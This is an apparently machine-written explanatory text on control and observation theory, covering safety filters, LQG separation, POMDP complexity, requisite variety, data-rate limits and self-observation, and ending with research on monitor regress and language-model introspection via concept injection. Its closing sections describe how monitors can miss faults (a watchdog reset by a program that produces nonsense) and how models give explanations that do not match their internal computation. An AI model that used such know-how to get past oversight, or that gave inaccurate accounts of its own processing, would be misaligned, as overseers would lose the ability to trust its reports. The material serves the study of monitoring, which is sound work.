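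A *safety filter* automates this calculation. It sits between the main controller and the brakes or motors, passing on each proposed command if the system could still be kept safe afterward and substituting a safe command otherwise. A filter designed for bounded measurement error tests every state within the error bound, not only the estimated one. In the car, it would let the driver continue at constant speed only if braking at the next check would still stop the car in time in the worst case consistent with the readings. If it checks ten times a second, the car may cover 2.1 m between checks, so the filter must intervene once the reading falls below 49.2 m.

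The guarantee depends on the error bound being correct. If fog makes the distance sensor read 10 m too far, a car that brakes at a reading of 47.1 m is really 37.1 m from the obstacle. At a true speed of 21 m/s, it hits the obstacle at about 8.4 m/s. Designers can allow for fog with a larger bound, but then the car keeps a longer distance in clear weather too, unless it can measure the visibility.

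Margins also work here because braking early is harmless, so one action is safe in every state that fits the readings. If a lorry is following close behind, braking early is dangerous too. The car then needs a margin against braking too early as well as too late, and if its instruments are poor enough, the two margins overlap. When they do, the car has the same problem as the drone, because some states require one action, others require the opposite, and the controller cannot tell from its measurements which kind of state it is in.

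### When estimation and control can be designed separately

The filter for the car had to account for uncertainty in the estimate, but in one important class of problems the controller can ignore it. Luenberger's result in the last section was that a linear estimator and a linear control rule, designed separately, are stable together if each is stable alone. The *separation principle* is the further result that separate design is also the best possible when the system is linear, the disturbances and measurement errors are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), and the cost is an average of squares of the state and the inputs. Problems that meet these conditions are called linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problems.

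The optimal LQG controller consists of a Kalman filter, which is the state estimator with the smallest average squared error, and the feedback rule that would be best if the state were known exactly. The controller applies this rule to the estimate as if it were the true state. This is optimal because, in a linear system with known inputs, the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of the estimate. For a single variable x with estimate x̂, the expected value of x² is x̂² plus the variance of the error. The controller can influence only the first term, so it has no reason to probe the system or to act more cautiously when the estimate is uncertain.

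The tiger problem does not meet these conditions. There are two possible states, and listening improves the estimate of which one holds, while opening a door erases it. A controller that treated the most probable state as certain would open a door after one report and lose 6.5 points on average. A weaker separation still holds in any POMDP, where one component can compute the belief state and another can choose the action, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' design. The second component needs the whole belief, not just the most probable state.

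The separation principle also assumes a single controller that remembers all its measurements. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a linear, quadratic and Gaussian problem with two controllers that do not share their measurements. According to the lecture page *EECI09*, he proved that a nonlinear controller performs better than the best affine one, where affine means a linear rule plus a constant.

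In one version, the state starts as a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller measures it exactly and can shift it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second controller gets a reading with a typical error of 1 and can then shift the state without penalty. The final penalty is the square of whatever remains. If the first controller does nothing, the second removes most of the state but cannot remove the error in its reading, and the average penalty is about 0.96. No pair of linear rules does noticeably better.

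The first controller can instead move the state to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, at an average cost of about 0.40. The second controller then needs only the sign, which its reading almost always gives correctly, so it can cancel the state almost exactly. The total cost is still about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules. In effect, the first controller uses the state to send the second a message that survives the noise. When the initial spread is wider and shifts are penalized less, the first controller can round to a finer grid, and the advantage over linear rules grows without limit.

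Başar shows in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that, with the same division of information among controllers, linear policies are optimal for some objectives and not for others. A designer with several controllers therefore cannot assume that good estimates and good control rules will produce a good system.

Even with one controller and every condition met, the best design for the model may be dangerous on the real machine. When the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal rule for a system with one input keeps it stable whenever the actuator pushes more than half as hard as the model assumes, with no upper limit. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such guarantee remains when an estimator supplies the state.

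Doyle proved it with a system of two variables that passes the rank test:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₂ + u

Random disturbances act on both variables, and a noisy sensor measures x₁. The designer chooses q, the weight on errors in the state relative to control effort, and σ is the model's disturbance intensity relative to the sensor noise. The optimal feedback gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the optimal estimator gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator pushes m times as hard as the model assumes, stability requires 1 + (1 − m)df to be positive. When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 percent too strong. Larger values of q and σ can make this tolerance arbitrarily small, and a slightly weak actuator can then destabilise the system as well.

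The trouble arises partly because the estimator uses the model to predict the effect of each input, so an error in the modelled actuator strength corrupts both the estimate and the action. Doyle showed that an optimal LQG controller can still be fragile to modelling errors, so engineers must test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which makes the estimate slightly worse but the loop more tolerant of such errors.

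### How hard it is to find a safe policy

A safe or optimal policy may exist and still be very hard to find. Under partial observation, a plan must specify the next action for every possible series of observations. In the tiger problem, a four-step plan needs an action for each of 15 situations: one at the start, then two, four and eight. With three possible actions, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, such plans. A fifth step raises the number to about 600 trillion. A controller that received no observations would need only a list of four actions, and there are 81 such lists.

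*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that when the controller sees the state, an algorithm can find the optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most computer scientists believe take more than polynomial time. The paper also shows that, in general, there is probably no efficient program for carrying out the optimal policy, even if the designer has unlimited time to prepare it in advance.

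Finding a policy can remain hard even when the designer settles for less than the best one. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that, for several versions of the problem, a designer must choose between efficient computation and a guarantee of coming within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best policy. Looking only for policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this version in the class NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE, but the problem is still very hard.

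*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem with no time limit, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same is true of POMDPs that run forever, including those where the aim is to avoid certain states, so the result applies directly to safety.

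These results concern programs that must handle every possible problem, but a particular problem may be easy. The best policy for the tiger problem requires counting only to two. Some of the undecidable cases also depend on very fine distinctions. Kaelbling and colleagues note that when the model discounts future rewards, a long enough finite plan comes as close as you like to the best infinite one. An algorithm can therefore approximate the best achievable value, even if it cannot always determine whether that value is just above or below a threshold.

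Worst-case safety is also decidable for a finite system, because it requires tracking only sets of possible states, without probabilities, and there are finitely many such sets. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* studies plans of this kind, which run forever and always keep the system in the desired states. For a large system, the search for such a plan may still take far too long to complete.

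Designers rarely need to solve the general problem, because they can choose a simple controller and check it. This is usually much easier than searching every possible policy. If the controller has 5 memory settings and the modelled system has 1,000 states, the combined system has at most 5,000 states, and standard methods can compute its probability of failure. If a search finds no safe policy, there may be none, as with the drone and the two pads, or the search may have missed one.

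In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, though an approximate method had found a very good policy for a robot in a hallway with 89 states. Later approximate methods have handled problems with millions of states by concentrating on the beliefs that a controller is likely to reach, and engineers have applied POMDPs to aircraft collision avoidance. This concentration makes the methods fast but may also cause them to miss a rare sequence of events, so a safety case for the resulting controller needs separate tests of the situations that the planner seldom visited.

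## How much information a controller needs

Several theorems set a minimum for the information a controller must receive, whatever its policy. They come from control theory, information theory and cybernetics, a field that flourished in the mid-20th century and studied regulation in machines and living things.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published the *law of requisite variety* in 1956. It limits how steady a regulator can hold an outcome by counting the responses the regulator has. Suppose that six disturbances can strike a system, the regulator has two responses, and the letters a to f stand for outcomes:

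| Disturbance | Outcome after response 1 | Outcome after response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

A regulator that always gives response 1 allows all six outcomes. If it gives response 1 to disturbances 1, 2 and 3 and response 2 to the others, only a, b and c happen. No rule can leave fewer than three outcomes for the six disturbances, because each outcome appears once in each of the two columns and so can follow from at most two disturbances.

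*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general rule as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is the variety that passive buffering, such as insulation, removes before the regulator acts. If insulation made the six disturbances alike in pairs, K would be one bit, and two responses could leave as few as two outcomes.

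The same counting applies to sensors. Suppose a regulator has six responses, one suited to each of six disturbances, but its sensor has only two possible readings. At least three disturbances then share a reading and get the same response, so they still lead to at least three different outcomes.

All this assumes that no column repeats a letter, and real systems often don't meet that condition. A submarine can escape waves of every size by diving, which would add a third column with the same letter in every row. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These views are compatible. The theorem is certain wherever its assumption holds, but a designer has to examine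 the system to find out whether it does.

The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how good or bad they are. If outcome c is an explosion, the regulator can swap its responses to disturbances 3 and 6 so that f happens instead. This is much better, but there are still three possible outcomes.

### The data-rate theorem

An unstable system creates new uncertainty at every step, so its controller needs a continuing supply of information. Suppose a quantity x quadruples at each step and the controller then adds a correction u:

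x(t+1) = 4x(t) + u(t)

At first the controller knows only that x lies in an interval 1 unit wide. One step later the interval is 4 units wide. The correction moves the interval but can't narrow it, because it adds the same amount to every possible value. With a one-bit message, the controller can learn which half of the interval x is in. That leaves a width of 2, so the width doubles with each step and reaches 1,024 after ten. With a two-bit message, it can learn which quarter x is in, which returns the width to 1. Dividing the interval unevenly doesn't help, since one of the four pieces must be at least a quarter of the whole.

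Two bits per step are just enough without disturbances, but too few if disturbances continue. If a disturbance can add up to half a unit in either direction, the interval grows to 5 units and a two-bit message reduces it to 1.25. The width then increases by a quarter of a unit at every step, without limit. With three bits per step, it settles at 0.25 units. The controller therefore needs more than 2 bits per step on average, which it could get by alternating two-bit and three-bit messages.

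The *data-rate theorem* extends this to linear systems with several modes. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the standard condition as

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the modes with |λᵢ| > 1

where R is the number of bits per step and λᵢ is the factor by which mode i grows. A system with one mode that doubles, one that quadruples and one that halves needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The shrinking mode adds nothing, because uncertainty about it fades by itself.

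The bits must also carry information about the growing modes, which make up the unstable part of the state. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) therefore counts only the information that the observations carry about that part. The sensor that could not detect the falling rod could send a million bits a second and still not meet the minimum, because none of them would be about the rod's fall.

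The basic theorem assumes a known linear system and an error-free channel. If the growth factor in the example could be anything from 3 to 5, a value known to lie between 10 and 11 would next lie between 30 and 55, an interval 25 units wide instead of 4. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives data-rate limits that depend on both this uncertainty and the instability. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that similar methods can hold a linear system at a point, keep it within a region or stabilise it from any starting state, but that these are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems.

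A noisy channel can be inadequate even if its average capacity is far above the minimum. Suppose each message to the controller carries 100 bits, but the channel loses one message in ten at random, and the error quadruples with each loss. Five losses in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and multiply the error by 4⁵, or 1,024. Each further loss makes the run ten times less likely but multiplies the squared error by 16, so the average squared error grows without limit, although the error is usually small. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves more generally that, unless the channel can deliver some messages with no chance of error, the probability of a large excursion falls at best as a power of the excursion's size, much more slowly than it would under a bell curve.

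Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, meeting the minimum rate only makes it possible to keep the state bounded, and the bound may be too wide for safety. *Action-Directed Information* adds that a system can remain predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

### What feedback can add to blind control

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd measured control by the uncertainty it removes. They used Shannon's *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. The *mutual information* I(X;C) between a state X and a controller C is the average amount by which the controller's reading reduces the entropy of the state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

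ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes and ΔH_open is the most that a blind, or open-loop, controller could remove.

Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping it blindly leaves it equally likely to be in either position. A controller that sees the switch can flip it only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right only 85 percent of the time, it supplies about 0.39 bits, and the same rule removes 0.39 bits of uncertainty. If the controller also had a button that reset the switch to 0 from either position, it could remove the whole bit without seeing the switch.

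On average, a reading lowers the entropy from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). When the controller then picks an action, it is in the same position as a blind controller that started with the narrower distribution, so the action can remove at most ΔH_open more. An observer who hasn't seen the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain about the result, so the total reduction can't exceed the bound of I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

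The argument works only if ΔH_open is the most entropy that blind control can remove from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four bins. Action A moves the contents of bin 2 into bin 1. Action B moves the contents of bins 3 and 4 into bin 1, and moves the contents of bins 1 and 2 into bins 3 and 4. Used blindly, either action removes half a bit. A one-bit sensor that shows which pair of bins holds the object lets the controller always put it in bin 1, which removes two bits. This is consistent with the bound because action A, used blindly, would remove a full bit if the object started in bin 1 or 2 with equal probability.

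Likewise, the uncertainty in the quantity that quadruples grows by 2 bits per step under every available correction, so ΔH_open is −2. The controller must therefore gather at least 2 bits per step to stop the growth.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single action. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) addresses control that continues indefinitely. In a steady state, the controller must gain information about the system as fast as the system's own motion makes the old information outdated.

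Entropy alone is also a poor measure of success. A controller that always leaves the switch at 1 removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it at 0, even if 1 starts a fire. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) uses a different measure, how far an agent can steer the world, and finds that a single observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of steering.

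### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant made the more ambitious claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. People have since applied this claim to brains, organisms and AI, but the theorem Ashby and Conant proved is much narrower.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system event s, with fixed probabilities, and a response r, which together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another for the same s. Shifting probability to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution more uneven, which would lower its entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each s. If several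 responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator thus chooses r as a function of s, and Conant and Ashby's proof uses "model" to mean only this function.

The regulator in the table of disturbances qualifies as a model, although it only separates the disturbances into two groups. A submarine that always dives also qualifies, because a function can give the same response to every input. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". They still conclude that designers must now make models and that a successful, efficient brain must model its environment.

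Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem would count a regulator as a model even if it simply copied the system's state to its output. He also points out that the proof lets the regulator see the state perfectly, although the original paper's diagrams do not. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Some work still accepts the idea that regulation requires an internal model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts it but rejects the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious.

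Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a reason to store information. It receives some data, keeps a summary, and later receives more data that determine which decision it faces. Similarly, an operator writing a note for the next shift doesn't know which emergency her colleague will have to handle. If any two different sets of probabilities for the plant's state would call for different actions in at least one possible emergency, the note must distinguish them. The shortest note that always allows the best decision then contains only the probabilities, which are called the belief state in a POMDP. If the next shift only had to decide whether to start one pump, one word would be enough.

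In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by weakening what "having a model" means. They consider a set of acceptable joint states of a regulator and its environment that the pair never leaves. For each state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set and treat the list as what the regulator "believes". These attributed beliefs always update consistently with the regulator's actions and sensor readings. But the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one unchanging belief. As they say, the theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to build a model first.

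### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result for linear systems, the *internal model principle*. Under this principle, a controller that works from the error, the gap between target and output, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and targets. The requirement applies when the controller has to drive the error to zero despite persistent disturbances, even if the system differs slightly from the designer's model.

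Suppose a heater supplies 1 kW for every degree that a room is below 20 °C, and the room steadily loses 3 kW. The room settles at 17 °C, because the heater supplies the missing 3 kW only when the room is 3 degrees too cold. A heater ten times as responsive still leaves it 0.3 degrees short. To remove the error completely, the controller can also keep a running total of past errors and use it to set the heater. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and it can then hold the heater at 3 kW. Left alone, the total stays constant, just as the heat loss does, and in this sense it is a model of the disturbance. If the heat loss rose and fell over 24 hours, the controller would need a component that oscillated with the same period. (A designer who knew the loss exactly could fix the heater at 3 kW, but the error would return as soon as the loss changed.)

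Conant and Ashby's "model" is a rule for responding to the current state, whereas Francis and Wonham's is a part of the controller that can reproduce the disturbance over time. This part doesn't need to represent the room's walls or furniture, and a designer who can tolerate an error of 0.3 degrees doesn't need it. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists conditions under which designers can build regulators with an internal model. One condition is that the motion remaining under perfect regulation must be stable.

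Kai Cai and Wonham later restated the principle using only sets and functions. In a simplified version, a function α takes each external state x to the next, and γ(x) is the controller's state when the outside world is in state x. The theorem makes two assumptions. One is feedback, here meaning that the controller's current state alone determines its next state. The other is observability, which means that no two external states produce the same endless sequence of controller states. If two external states did correspond to the same controller state, feedback would keep the controller's states equal forever, and observability rules that out. Each external state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's update rule α_C satisfies

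α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

so the controller moves in step with the outside world.

Feedback without observability gives a much weaker model. If a disturbance cycles through four phases and the controller alternates between "odd" and "even", the two stay synchronized, but the controller never distinguishes phase 1 from phase 3. The result is more general than the 1976 theorem because it doesn't need linear equations. In this simple form, though, its assumptions are nearly as strong as its conclusion, since they already require the controller's states to distinguish every external state over time.

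### What a thermostat needs to know

Virgo and colleagues describe a good thermostat as one that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. Suppose a thermostat checks the temperature once an hour, turning the heater on if it is below 22 °C and off otherwise. Suppose also that in an hour the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees and doesn't fall with the heater on, and falls by at most 3 degrees and doesn't rise with it off. A room that starts between 19 °C and 25 °C then stays in that range indefinitely, and the thermostat uses one bit of information an hour.

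The thermostat has no information about the weather, the number of people in the room or how well the walls hold heat. It doesn't need any, because these affect its task only through the temperature, which it measures. Whether it contains a model depends on the definition. It is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because its response depends on the state, and an observer following Virgo and colleagues could say that it "believes" the room is below 22 °C whenever the heater is on. It has no internal model of the heat loss, so the temperature varies within the band.

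A thermostat could control the room's temperature more tightly if it had information about a disturbance before the room was affected. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in cold air. A reflex in its brain makes the body produce more heat only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin detect the cold air and trigger the response before then. A sensor outside the house could similarly let the thermostat turn on the heater before the room cools. But if the night is so cold that the room cools even with the heater on, more measurements won't keep it warm, because the thermostat has no stronger response.

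A controller thus needs information only about the variables it must regulate and the disturbances that reach them, in enough detail to choose between its available actions. However, which variables it must regulate depends on what people want from it. If the heater leaks carbon monoxide, a thermostat can hold the room at 21 °C while the people in it are poisoned. They need a carbon monoxide alarm, because measuring the temperature more precisely won't reveal the leak.

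## How far a system can observe itself

If a thermostat's own temperature sensor sticks at 21 °C, the pipes can freeze while every reading stays normal. A system that checks its own condition has to store the result somewhere, and if it stores the result in itself, the record takes up part of the system it describes.

Suppose a small machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to record the state of the whole machine. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states but only 2⁴, or 16, records. Some record must therefore cover at least 64 states, whatever code the designer chooses. Even with 9-bit records, some record would cover at least two states. A 10-bit record would fill the whole memory, so it would just be the state itself.

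### Observers inside the system

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they change at random. According to *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010), two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to the observer if the observer's own part is in the same state in both. The observer's result is a feature of that part, so it must also be the same.

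The argument assumes that the whole can vary while the observer's part stays the same, but this can be false for the states that occur. If the machine's other six bits always hold copies of bits in the record, only 16 of the 1,024 states ever occur, and each has a different record.

This limit applies to the machine's present state, and a part can sometimes hold a 
complete record of an earlier one. Suppose five bits of the machine start out blank and then copy the other five. The copy gives the exact state of the whole machine just before the copying, including the blank part, but it goes out of date as soon as one of the original bits changes. An engineer outside the machine can also read the 4-bit part at three successive steps and collect 12 bits, which may be enough to determine all ten, much as two position readings determined the cart's velocity. The 4-bit part can't do this itself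 because it has no room to store the three readings.

*The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) questions a different premise of Breuer's, that physical states can fully represent statements about what an observer has experienced. This objection matters for human observers in quantum physics, but it does little to weaken the counting argument for a machine, because a machine's record is only a pattern of bits.

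### Questions about the answer itself

Sometimes an observer cannot answer even a single yes-or-no question, however much memory it has. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an "inference device" as anything with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion. The setup includes the question and any information or program the device receives. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The definition covers devices that observe the present, predict the future or recall the past.

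If a device lights a lamp for yes and leaves it dark for no, either answer to the question "Is the lamp dark?" will be wrong. Therefore, no device can infer its own conclusion, and Wolpert proves that every device has some yes-or-no question it cannot be sure of answering correctly. Neither more computing power nor loading the correct answer into the program beforehand helps. Wolpert argues that, in this limited sense, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction, even in a deterministic universe.

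Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion by requiring that a perfect observer of a yes-or-no property can also test for its opposite. The argument depends on this requirement. If the only permitted question were "Is the lamp lit?", the observer would always be right, but its answer would carry no information.

A bystander can see whether the lamp is dark. Wolpert also proves that, for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some possible device can infer it. The impossibility result concerns a device's conclusion about that same conclusion, and does not rule out a device measuring its own temperature or battery charge.

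### Self-prediction

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine governed by classical physics could not predict all of its own future. It would need complete, current information about itself, but receiving that information would change its state. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* explains that Popper's argument also assumes that extracting information requires an interaction, which disturbs the system in ways that classical mechanics alone cannot trace. Physicists usually get around this by measuring with something else, such as light, whose effect on the object can be very small. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) identifies a further difficulty for an observer inside the system: the interaction alters the observer as well as the object.

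Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a subtler argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of your brain that you will order tea. If your beliefs are part of your brain's state, believing the forecast changes the state the scientist used. The scientist can allow for this and make a forecast that is correct if you believe it. But that forecast may be wrong if you don't, so you would not necessarily be wrong to reject it. MacKay accepted that the scientist might predict your choice accurately by keeping the forecast secret.

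Both arguments depend on the information changing something that matters to the prediction, and a predictor can often allow for the change. If a program reports the free space on a disk by writing a 100-byte line to a log on that disk, the report uses some of that space, but the program can subtract 100 bytes first. In mathematical terms, the predictor needs a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains true after the system receives it. Some systems have none. If an engineer wires a lamp to do the opposite of whatever a machine predicts, every prediction that reaches the lamp will be wrong.

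Wolpert criticises earlier work on self-prediction on similar grounds. He calls it informal and argues that adaptive control theory refutes the claim that a predictor cannot account for how learning a prediction about its own future will affect it. An adaptive controller revises its rules as it gathers data, and its designer can account for those revisions in advance.

### Complete descriptions and useful ones

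Self-description is certainly possible, since programmers can write a program that prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it. The method also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction. It uses the same words once as an instruction and once as data, so it doesn't have to contain an endless series of copies of itself.

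The program has an easier task than Breuer's observer. It only has to print its source code, which is one fixed text. It doesn't have to distinguish that text from alternatives or describe its memory, which changes as it runs. Printing the code also doesn't reveal everything the program will do, since by Rice's theorem no general procedure can answer every question about programs' behaviour. Running a copy doesn't always help either. If a program begins by running a complete copy of itself to find out what it will do, each copy starts another and none of them finishes.

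Self-monitoring is often useful even when the record is far too small to identify the state. Some computers store a parity bit with every eight bits of data, chosen so that the nine bits contain an even number of 1s. If a fault flips any one of the nine, the count becomes odd and a simple check detects it. The check divides the 512 possible states of the nine bits into two groups of 256, so it reveals very little about which state they are in. But the designer wants to detect one-bit faults, and flipping one bit always moves the nine bits from one group to the other. Flipping two bits leaves them in the same group, so the check misses it.

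### Monitors that need monitors

The circuit that checks parity can also fail. A second circuit could check the first, but then the second would need checking too, and so on without end.

Having two monitors check each other doesn't completely remove the problem. Wolpert proves that no two devices can infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose monitors A and B each light a lamp to answer yes and leave it dark to answer no, and each can always answer correctly about the other's lamp. An operator could then ask A whether B's lamp is lit and ask B whether A's lamp is dark. A is right only if the lamps match, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. The theorem rules out guaranteed answers to every such question, but two monitors can still catch many of each other's faults.

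In practice, engineers stop the regress with a last monitor that is simple enough to test thoroughly. A common choice is a *watchdog timer*, a counter that restarts the computer unless the main program resets the counter at regular intervals, which a frozen program can't do. The timer needs almost no information about the program, but for that reason it won't detect a program that keeps resetting it while producing nonsense.

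Engineers can also arrange for a monitor's failure to trigger the safe response. On many railways, a current through the rails holds a signal at green. A train turns the signal red by diverting the current, and a broken wire or dead battery also turns it red by stopping the current. When a monitor could fail without such a visible effect, engineers can test it by creating the condition it should detect, such as by holding a source of smoke under a smoke alarm.

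A second monitor reduces the risk most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If two monitors each miss 1 fault in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 fault in 10,000. But if half of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, both will miss at least 1 fault in 200. At some point the designer stops adding monitors and accepts the remaining risk.

### What would count as introspection

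A language model might help monitor itself by reporting on its internal state. Such reports are hard to evaluate because models learn from human writing about thoughts, feelings and computers, so they can produce a plausible account without access to their activations.

To count as introspection, a report should be caused by the state it describes, and an outside observer who reads the same text should not be able to work it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four more precise conditions:

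- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed with it.
- *Internality*: the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through the model's earlier output, which anyone could read.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has internally represented a fact about its own state before describing it, and isn't just putting an impulse into words.

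A model that describes itself as a neural network is correct, but it may have learned that sentence in training and would write it whatever its activations were. It is harder to tell whether a model registered a thought before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates the part of a model that makes it likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" as a natural reply, then add "love" because that word has become likely. Its answer is correct, but it may not have registered the thought before answering.

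A case of addition shows how far an explanation can be from the internal method. In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Anybody who knew school arithmetic could have given this explanation without seeing the activations. (A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful to how it reached an answer, but that is a separate problem.)

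Even when a model correctly states what it knows, the statement may not come from the knowledge itself. Lindsey cites earlier work in which the mechanism that recognised whether a model knew about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the recognition mechanism can give a wrong reading if a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts.

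### Earlier tests of self-prediction

Before researchers tried to alter internal states directly, they tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether their answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further on a narrow task) to make these predictions. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that same behaviour, though only on fairly simple tasks. They concluded that a model had privileged access to information about itself.

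Song and colleagues later argued that similarity could explain the advantage in self-prediction, since models predict other models better when the two are alike, and a model is most like itself. Lindsey reports that they found no additional advantage after accounting for similarity. Lindsey thinks that models do have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that the experiments do not show that models are explicitly aware of their internal processing.

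Some self-reports are hard to explain by a model's familiarity with its past answers. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, as a buyer might weigh price against size. According to Lindsey's summary, the models could then report the weights accurately without observing their own choices. This suggests that training can give a model information it can report about what it has learned to do, though a learned tendency of this kind is stable, unlike a passing internal state.

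### The concept-injection experiments

*Concept injection* tests whether a model can report a temporary state that the researcher has created in it. As in the smoke-alarm test, the researcher introduces a known signal and checks for a response. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* reported the results on 29 October 2025.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing activations to the next. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after asking it about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers called a *concept vector*.

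Lindsey next told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials Lindsey added a concept vector to one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, and on control trials added nothing. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, identified the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excluded cases where the model might have inferred the concept from its own output. Another Claude model graded the answers.

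Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. This is a best case, since Lindsey chose the settings after trying many combinations. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. That is strong evidence of a difference between injection and control trials, although the control result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent.

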